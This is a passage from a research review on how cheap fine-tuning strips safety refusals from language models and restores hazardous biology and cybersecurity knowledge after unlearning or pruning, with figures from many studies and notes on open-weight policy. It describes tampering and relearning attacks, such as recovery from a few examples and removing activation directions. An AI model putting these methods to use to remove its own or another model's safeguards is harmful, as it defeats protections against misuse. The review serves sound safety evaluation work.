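The average loss was 13.4%. The Llama-3.1 model's largest drop was in following precise instructions, from 79.9% to 30.9%. All six models also made more unsupported statements when summarising a conversation. Three became less helpful with cyberattacks, despite refusing less. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Multiple-choice scores had not shown this drop, which is a reason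 for some caution about Lermen and colleagues' result.

But the damage seems to come from how the fine-tuning was done, not from the loss of refusals. Halloran used the same training settings for all six models, and nearly all the training examples had nothing to do with harmful requests. Halloran also tested a method that edits the weights without any training, which lowered the models' general performance by only 2.2% on average. The Llama-3.1 model's refusal rate fell to 9.9% with no average loss in performance. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) searched over settings in *TamperBench*, and all 21 of their models lost their safeguards with at most a 10% drop in general ability. Careless fine-tuning may well produce a poor model, but an attacker can probably avoid this by choosing the method and settings carefully.

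### Hosted and downloaded models

Developers can reply that safety training was designed to handle conversations with a model, not changes to its weights. On a hosted model, it works alongside filters and monitoring, so a user who gets past a refusal may still be blocked by a filter or lose their account.

The reply is convincing for hosted models that customers cannot fine-tune, but less so where a company sells fine-tuning. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying weakness, since Qi and colleagues got their 20-cent result on a hosted model. OpenAI's checks on training data at the time flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. A hosting company can still mix safety examples into a customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 23.0%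 instead of 91.8%. The company can also test the new model before the customer uses it and keep filtering its output.

None of this is available with downloaded weights. Refusals still protect people who run the model unmodified, and they may put off someone who is curious about causing harm but unwilling to make an effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar point about filters released alongside open weights, which are trivial to disable but can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. The ready-made modified copies weaken even this protection, because downloading one takes no more skill than downloading the original.

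Gomes notes that European Union guidelines place duties on those who modify a model only when the modification is significant, and that removing refusals takes far too little computation to qualify as significant.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the best open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months, and that an assessment of the worst they could do has to include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also accepts the need to consider malicious fine-tuning. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore assume that a determined user will remove its refusals, and assess what the model could do without them.

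## How little fine-tuning undoes unlearning?

Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge that safety training leaves in place, but so far it mostly hasn't made an attacker's job much harder. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 5 to 128 short texts has restored most of what the common methods suppressed, often with texts that did not contain the missing facts.

### What the methods do to a model

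Let p be the probability that a model assigns to a text. Ordinary training raises log p, and gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowers it for texts in the forget set. Because log p has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this damages the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds the α·L(retain) term from the first section, which keeps the model good at the retain set, but the forget term still has no lower limit.

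Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade as the text becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss used by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, simplifies to

(2/β)·log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. At the start r is 1, and as r falls towards 0 the loss approaches 0, so there is little left to gain. The push on log p has strength 2r^β/(1 + r^β), whereas in gradient ascent it is always 1. With β at 0.05, the value Łucki and colleagues chose, the push starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once the text is 10²⁰ times less probable. (That factor is not extreme for a whole passage, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) NPO on its own still wrecked their model,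 so they added a retain term like the one in gradient difference.

RMU works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. Let h(t) be the activity at a chosen layer when the model reads token t, and h₀(t) the activity of the original model at the same point. RMU minimises

average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far along it the activity should go. The first term pushes the activity for all forbidden text to the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activity for other text where it was. Training changes only a few early layers, which are layers 5 to 7 in the public RMU version of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues found that certain keywords cause the resulting model to scramble the activity for every later token in the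 prompt.

A model can do well on any of these losses while the knowledge stays in its weights. This seems especially likely with RMU, because it leaves the later layers' weights unchanged and only scrambles their input.

### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment in which the fine-tuning data could not supply the answers. For each of several subjects, they collected 785 facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help you guess when Pac-Man came out. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups, or 628 facts, and tested it on the fifth. They did this with two different test groups, tried several learning rates, and reported the best result.

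The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used questions with four options. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material dropped by at most 5%. Their measure of success was

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the 157 facts after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining)

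The model had learned three of the subjects in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. On these, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates the recovery because the formula includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate is 88%, but subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 81%.

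Stronger unlearning did little to prevent relearning. On the dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%, and retraining still produced a high score on the test facts.

For the fourth subject, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birth years, so retraining recovered little or nothing after these two methods.

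Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. If so, tests that use invented facts will make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. They have only one such dataset, though, and in an earlier version of the paper retraining did recover the birthdays. Some names in that version appeared twice with different years, and correcting this reversed the result.

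As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on the 157 test birthdays was 31.2%. Learning 628 birthdays therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the other 157. The pretrained facts have no such control, because every copy of Llama 3 has already learned them. For those facts, the argument depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose ones that are independent of each other.

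The researchers also checked that retraining can recover knowledge that is still in the model. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the first half still held the birthdays. Retraining quickly raised it to 83%. A failure to recover anything would be harder to interpret, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on 628 of the facts might then leave the other 157 hidden.

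### A handful of examples

Łucki and colleagues used far less data. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on the same subject, to see whether unlearning was harder to undo. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Protection | Biology before fine-tuning | After 5 examples from the forget set | After 10 examples of general biology |
|---|---|---|---|
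| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

RMU was, if anything, easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was harder to undo, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearned more deeply. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of the lost biology knowledge may be due to general damage. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of general biology, all three models recovered completely.

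*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of unlearning methods. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 1,600 passages on hazardous biology, and then tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge. Five used the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives the best version of each method. The last column scores the unlearned model's written answers out of 10, to show whether it can still write properly.

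| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the most effective tampering | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
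| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 64% | 7.8 |

Every method that left a usable model lost more than 30 points of its apparent success. TAR, one of the methods designed to resist fine-tuning, was the only one to avoid such a loss, but its model could barely write.

Che and colleagues limited all their fine-tuning to 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the biology score by over 25 points. If each example had 512 tokens, the maximum length they used for the unlearning, fine-tuning on 128 examples would take about 0.003 exaFLOPs. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this would take nine seconds and cost one cent.

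The 57% figure for RMU probably understates what fine-tuning can recover, since Łucki and colleagues brought their RMU model back to within 2 points of the original. Ataee and Triantafillou found that, across 11 unlearned models, those whose internals had changed most on the forbidden subject tended to regain the most (rank correlation 0.65). A large change in how a model processes a subject therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

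### Which data brings the knowledge back?

An attacker who doesn't have the forget set may still be able to recover the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on loosely related text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. In one test they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, and then used unlearning to remove this material. To recover it, they fine-tuned the model on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered Hermione Granger before unlearning, Emily after unlearning, and Hermione Granger again after the recovery. Such attempts succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, and less often when it had gone further.

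To test relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on paragraphs of general background, which a GPT model wrote from public articles. They made sure that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. GPT-4 then rated the relevance of each model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.20. Fine-tuning also raised the average from 1.09 to 5.20 after unlearning by gradient difference, and from 1.00 to 5.08 after NPO. Because the ratings measure relevance rather than correctness, they are weaker evidence than a rise in accuracy would be.

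A smaller experiment suggests why fine-tuning on loosely related text can undo unlearning. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared side by side. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They fine-tuned it for 17 steps on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, in 97% of tests if it had occurred five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. The unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the link between them.

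Less relevant text was much less effective. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on unrelated text is enough to undo unlearning, partly because they define "unrelated" differently. Łucki and colleagues describe their ten examples of general biology as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used the same collection of general biology papers but class it as related. They tested variants of RMU on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on between 5 and 1,000 samples. A small number of samples from the forget set or from general biology restored the knowledge fully, while Wikipedia articles did not restore it at all. The two studies therefore agree that fine-tuning on general biology can restore the knowledge.

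Fine-tuning on one subject can also restore knowledge of another if the two were unlearned together. Dang and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. In the variant most like RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction, fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples raised the biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the 59.0% reached with five biology samples. The original model scored 63.9%.

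A likely explanation is that cybersecurity text triggers the same scrambling as biology text. Fine-tuning on it then trains the model to stop scrambling, which also restores the biology knowledge. Wikipedia articles don't trigger the scrambling, because Dang and colleagues used them as the retain set during unlearning, so fine-tuning on them doesn't train the model to stop it.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give a more general reason why the choice of text matters. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient that determines how fine-tuning changes the weight from input j to output i is

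∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the input and δᵢ is the error signal at the output. If a text leaves xⱼ near zero, fine-tuning on that text can hardly change the weight. Damage in weights that only the forgotten subject uses should therefore survive fine-tuning on other subjects. Chen and colleagues note that this is only a first approximation.

Their own experiments used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on this set, made the models unlearn some of the authors, and then fine-tuned them again on the remaining authors, the unlearned ones, or both. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily the model reproduces the unlearned answers.

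| Model | After unlearning | Fine-tuned on remaining authors | On forgotten authors | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, never taught the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| 1B, gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| 3B, never taught the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
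| 3B, gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| 3B, NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Fine-tuning on the remaining authors undid much of RMU in the smaller model but little of it in the larger one. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same fine-tuning undid gradient difference at both sizes. Chen and colleagues also used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is larger still. RMU lowered the model's accuracy from 58.3% to 47.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss.

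The results for gradient difference conflict with Deeb and Roger's. Both experiments tested facts taught by fine-tuning, but only Chen and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge, possibly because their unlearning was less thorough. After gradient difference, their models still scored two to three times as high as models that had never been trained on those facts.

Small changes to an unlearning method can affect how well it withstands fine-tuning on very little data. Dang and colleagues varied the direction in which their method pushes the model's activity. After fine-tuning on the same five biology samples, the score was 59.0% for a random direction, 44.8% for a direction associated with refusal and 29.1% for one associated with positive sentiment. Someone testing with only five samples could rate these as weak, moderate and strong protection, although somewhat more data undid them.

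The safest reading is that fine-tuning on a text can undo unlearning if it acts on whatever the unlearning changed. Text on a neighbouring subject usually does this, and general text sometimes does, depending on the method, the model and the developer's retain set.

### Does the fine-tuning teach the material again?

Che and colleagues, like Ataee and Triantafillou, fine-tuned on biology documents, including some from the forget set. Even so, it is implausible that the models simply learned the subject a second time. A gain of 25 points on the WMDP biology test means more than 300 additional correct answers out of 1,273, and a model could hardly have learned those from one update on 64 passages.

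As a more direct check, Chen and colleagues' table includes baseline models that were never taught about the forgotten authors but got the same fine-tuning as the others. After fine-tuning on both kinds of data together, the smaller baseline's score rose from 0.064 to 0.071, while the RMU model's rose from 0.105 to 0.742. Nearly all of the RMU model's gain must have come from what was still in its weights.

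Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge without any training. They compared the activity of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which unlearning had shifted it at each layer, and removed that component while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7% on biology, slightly above the original's 64.4%. It still reached 54.6% when they estimated the direction from the unlearned model alone. The same procedure raised the NPO model's score only to 45.1%, which again suggests that NPO changes the model more deeply, or at least that its effects don't lie along a single direction.

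The objection is stronger when the recovery data are plentiful or closely matched to the test. A thousand biology papers could teach a model something new, and so might Hu and colleagues' background paragraphs, which were written around 15 WMDP questions. Their experiment didn't measure how much such paragraphs teach by themselves, because it had no baseline model that had never been trained on the removed knowledge.

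### Facts and skills

Most of this evidence concerns separate facts, but someone planning an attack on a computer network also needs skills. Deeb and Roger deliberately excluded WMDP questions that test skills, such as those about which input makes a piece of code return a certain value, because practice on some of these would help with the rest.

Łucki and colleagues kept such questions in their cybersecurity test. Fine-tuning the RMU model on five examples from the forget set raised its score from 27.7% to 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This is only weak evidence that skills come back too, because the original model scored not far above guessing, so it had little skill to lose, and the test mixes skills with facts.

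Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is also easier than writing a useful one. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning readily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get the model to complete sentences on the same subject. Restoring a working ability may therefore be harder than restoring a test score, at least for RMU. Hu and colleagues also had much more success when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

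The best evidence on skills comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a model quickly relearned Korean, since a language is not a list of facts. The model was small, and they had not used any of the methods described here to suppress its Korean. But the same design would work for programming or laboratory planning, because it needs no independent facts, only a comparable model that never had the skill.

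## Do capabilities return after the neurons that carried them are pruned?

Pruning is more drastic than unlearning because it sets weights to zero, which erases any knowledge stored only in them. But a developer first has to find the right weights, which has proved difficult in a model that is already trained. When researchers pruned the neurons that responded most strongly to place names, retraining restored most of the model's ability to label names within two passes through the data. Pruning has worked better in models trained from the start to keep the unwanted knowledge in one removable part.

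### How pruning chooses what to delete

Developers usually prune a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, not to make it safer, so they look for the parts that matter least. The simplest criterion is the size of a weight, because a weight close to zero contributes little to the next neuron's input.

A more careful criterion estimates how much the model's error would rise without the weight. Near the end of training, when small adjustments no longer reduce the error, setting a weight w to zero raises it by about

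½·h·w²

where h measures how sharply the error climbs as the weight moves away from its trained value. If h is 0.1, deleting a weight of 1 adds 0.05 to the error. If h is 100, deleting a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5, so the smaller weight matters ten times as much. Calculating these curvatures exactly is very expensive for a large model. A recent alternative, *LEAP* (2026), learns which 50% to 60% of the weights to delete and leaves the others frozen.

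Someone who wants to remove an ability has the opposite aim and looks for the parts that matter most to it. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots judge this by activity. They usually take a neuron's average activity on a set of texts, ignoring its sign, as its importance I for that set, and calculate

score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1 and is likely to stay, although it is just as active on code.

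Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability from several language models by deleting 2% of the neurons in the MLP blocks at a time. After each round, they recalculated the scores used to choose neurons, because another part of a network often takes over the function of a deleted part. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, lowering accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. Lowering accuracy on code by 80% lowered accuracy on other text by about 20%. Programming was hardest to separate from other abilities in Pythia, the only one of their language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. How easily a model's abilities can be separated may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

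These results don't show how quickly the models could have learned to program again. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning was more likely than other methods to eradicate an ability, but considered a relearning test too costly. Nobody seems to have published one for their method since.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

The closest test is by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, going through the training data three times. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models with the original settings. As a comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen neurons from one model.

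The table gives the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses names or mislabels words. DistilBERT has 66 million weights and DistilGPT2 has 82 million.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
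| After 8 passes of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained most of it in two passes through the training data. The English part of the dataset has about 15,000 training sentences, and the models processed eight at a time, so two passes took roughly 3,750 weight updates. That is few compared with pretraining, but far more than the 16 or fewer that Che and colleagues needed to undo most unlearning methods in the previous section.

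Lo and colleagues also measured which layers contained the neurons that responded strongly to place names. Before pruning, 22% of these neurons were in DistilBERT's last layer and 14% were in layer 4, two layers earlier. After retraining, 9% were in the last layer and 20% were in layer 4. The concept moved to earlier layers in DistilGPT2 too, while in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across the network. This shift may be partly an artefact, since the pruning had removed many neurons from the last layers, and a ranking always puts some neurons at the top.

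The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes, its top five included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, "Maltese" and "Malaysian" ranked highest, but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had returned to the list, so the neuron was responding to both old and new concepts. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, though they caution that the relationship is loose.

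The experiment shows that a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere, but not how much of the old knowledge survived pruning. The retraining data contained more than 7,000 labelled place names, enough to teach the task again. Lo and colleagues did not train a suitable baseline, which would be a network of the same pruned shape that had never learned the task. Their scores also cover all kinds of names, not only places.

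In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the ones chosen for place names, which suggests that the ranking missed many of the neurons the model relied on. Lo and colleagues nevertheless take the drop in performance after concept pruning as confirmation that they removed important features. The drop is dramatic for DistilBERT, but without a comparison to random pruning, it is hard to tell whether losing the concept caused it or whether removing any half of the network would have done the same.

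### Recovery after compression

Compression methods such as LLM-Pruner, Sheared LLaMA and Minitron also normally retrain the model after pruning to restore general performance. The randomly pruned DistilGPT2 is a small example of this recovery. Removing half its neurons halved its score, but after eight passes of retraining it was slightly better than the original.

Such recoveries don't show that a deliberately deleted ability returns as easily. Compression spares the weights that matter most, so much of the model's knowledge remains when retraining begins, whereas selective pruning targets the weights the ability needs. Ordinary retraining text also gives the model constant practice with grammar and common facts but may contain nothing about virology. A good average score can hide the loss of a rare subject, and *LEAP* warns that compressed models may fail in different ways on unusual inputs.

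A full recovery doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived, because a pruned network may have enough capacity left to learn everything again. Lo and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with randomly deleted connections, trained from scratch, performed as well as complete ones.

### Training the knowledge into a removable part

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest that Lo and colleagues found quick relearning because it may be too difficult to find all the neurons behind an ability after training. They instead decide before training where the knowledge will go. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing masks these changes so that examples on a chosen subject mainly change one reserved region, which the developer deletes after training.

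The region tends to acquire related knowledge that nobody assigned to it. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. They suggest that once the region contains features that help to predict text on the subject, those features also help with related text that has no label. This would leave less error for the other weights to correct, so they would learn less about the subject.

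Early results on relearning were modest. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and routed those that mentioned forests or trees to one region of the model. They then deleted that region and retrained the model on 64 of the forest stories. After allowing for the general damage from the deletion, the model resisted retraining only about as well as one treated with RMU, although combining the two methods worked better than either alone. A model trained without the forest stories resisted retraining best.

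In a larger model, with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so most of the initial effect was general damage. They repaired this with 32 steps of training on web text, then trained the model for 20 steps on two biology papers. The error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, which suggests the region had absorbed more of the subject than those words. But they did not compare the model with one that had never been trained on the subject.

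### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and supplied the missing comparison. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. In simplified form, the training program changes each weight θᵢ after an example x according to

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ

where L is the prediction error, η the learning rate and mᵢ(x) the mask. For text labelled as biology, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others, so only the reserved weights learn from it. For some of the text labelled as other subjects, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, which trains the rest of the network to manage without them. The remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way. Cloud and colleagues had masked the error signals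 passing between layers instead, which disturbed the learning of other weights and let some of the unwanted knowledge through.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then deleted the reserved part, one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. To measure relearning, they fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on everything. They ran the same fine-tuning on a model unlearned by RMU and on two models trained on filtered data.

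| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

If the more strictly filtered model serves as the never-trained baseline, the savings score is 0.86 for RMU and 0 for selective gradient masking. The masked model's earlier training on biology therefore did not measurably speed up its relearning. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data, so the model had to relearn much of the subject.

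Counting the other half of the fine-tuning text, the run still takes only about 0.28 exaFLOPs, which would cost less than a dollar at the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The cost is low mostly because the model is small. It was too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so Shilov and colleagues had to measure how well it predicted encyclopedia articles, which is only loosely related to dangerous knowledge.

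The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation, and a weaker model may take longer to relearn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages, the masked model's relearning curve met that of the model trained without biology articles. Masking therefore looks about as resistant to relearning as filtering.

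Masking does seem to cope better than filtering with missing labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, which is consistent with absorption. Leakage into the other weights decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but these are very small models.

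### Separate modules for separate subjects

A developer may want to remove different subjects for different users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to every MLP block for each sensitive subject. During training on virology, for example, the virology module runs alongside the main network and learns from every batch, while the main network learns from only some. Deleting the module afterwards is meant to leave a model like one that never saw virology.

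Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much of a removed subject remains. The ratio is the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to predict the subject equally well, so a ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. They first tested the method on a model with 26 million weights trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the subjects to remove. They then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it is meant to forget.

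| Method | Compute ratio before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| Deleted modules | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The ratios are high even for data filtering because a model can learn most of what it needs for one kind of children's story from other kinds. The more important measure is the share of the remaining gap that fine-tuning closed, which was 89% for MaxEnt, 41% for filtering and 38% for the modules.

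The same pattern appeared in a model with 800 million weights whose modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens from each removed subject reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while the modular model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models. Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of data and measured the result, so their figures don't show how much training relearning takes and can't be compared directly with Shilov and colleagues' 350 steps.

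Resistance also increased as they scaled the models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the test became easier to withstand because they used half a million tokens at every size, although larger models had trained on more data. Calculated from their proportions, those tokens equal about a fifth of the original virology text for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker restoring a larger model could collect more text. They also did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

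A LoRA adapter can do the same job as a module. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model without the sensitive subjects, froze it, and taught each subject to a separate adapter. Removing an adapter restores the filtered model exactly, because that model's weights were never trained on the subject. The adapters worked about as well as the modules at 800 million weights, but worse when several subjects had to be available together or half the labels were missing.

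### When deletion works

Deletion removes knowledge only if the remaining weights don't also contain it. Roland and colleagues' experiments show this most directly, because they could control how often the main network learned from the sensitive text. After fine-tuning, the compute ratio on the deleted topics was 0.78 when the main network never learned from that text and 0.97 when it learned from every batch. In the second case, deleting the modules had almost no lasting effect because the main network held a second copy of the knowledge. But learning from the sensitive text also improved the main network, whose score on ordinary stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97 over the same range.

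A surviving copy of the knowledge can also come from other documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of neurons, alongside a shared set that learned from all of them. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article, but facts repeated in other articles survived. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, retraining reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps but did not reverse this kind of removal. Ghosal and colleagues meant to keep the shared facts, but a developer removing dangerous knowledge would have to treat all the documents that contain it as one source.

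Even a single fact may be stored in several places in an ordinary model. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the neurons and attention heads that a model uses to answer one kind of question about a fact. In a test on countries' official languages, switching these off lowered accuracy on that kind of question by 29% to 89%, but lowered accuracy on other kinds of question about the same fact by no more than 8%. Letting the model reason step by step also restored much of the lost accuracy. Pruning neurons chosen for their activity on multiple-choice questions could therefore make the test score collapse while leaving the fact available to anyone who asked for it differently. Elhelo and colleagues did not retrain their models, but their result helps to explain why pruning a finished model is so unreliable.

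A developer who releases open weights also has to delete the reserved part from the file first. Roland and colleagues could fully restore a subject without any training by turning its module back on, and anyone who downloaded the complete model could do the same.

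## Can removal after training be made to last?

Developers can build a removable part into a model only if they plan ahead. For finished models, researchers have looked for ways to make unlearning or safety training harder to undo. Most of these methods withstand a little fine-tuning but fail after more of it, and several that did well in their inventors' tests did much worse when other people tested them. Training a new network to imitate the unlearned model is more promising but can take as much compute as pretraining.

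Unlearning that does less damage to a model's other abilities doesn't necessarily last. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) limits this damage with a method that stops pushing the model to forget a token once its prediction there is uncertain enough. On questions about invented authors, the unlearned models resisted rewordings and adversarial prompts well. But one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, which had 40 to 400 questions, cut their combined score for forgetting and general ability by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for a competing method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that their training changes the model only just enough to hide the data.

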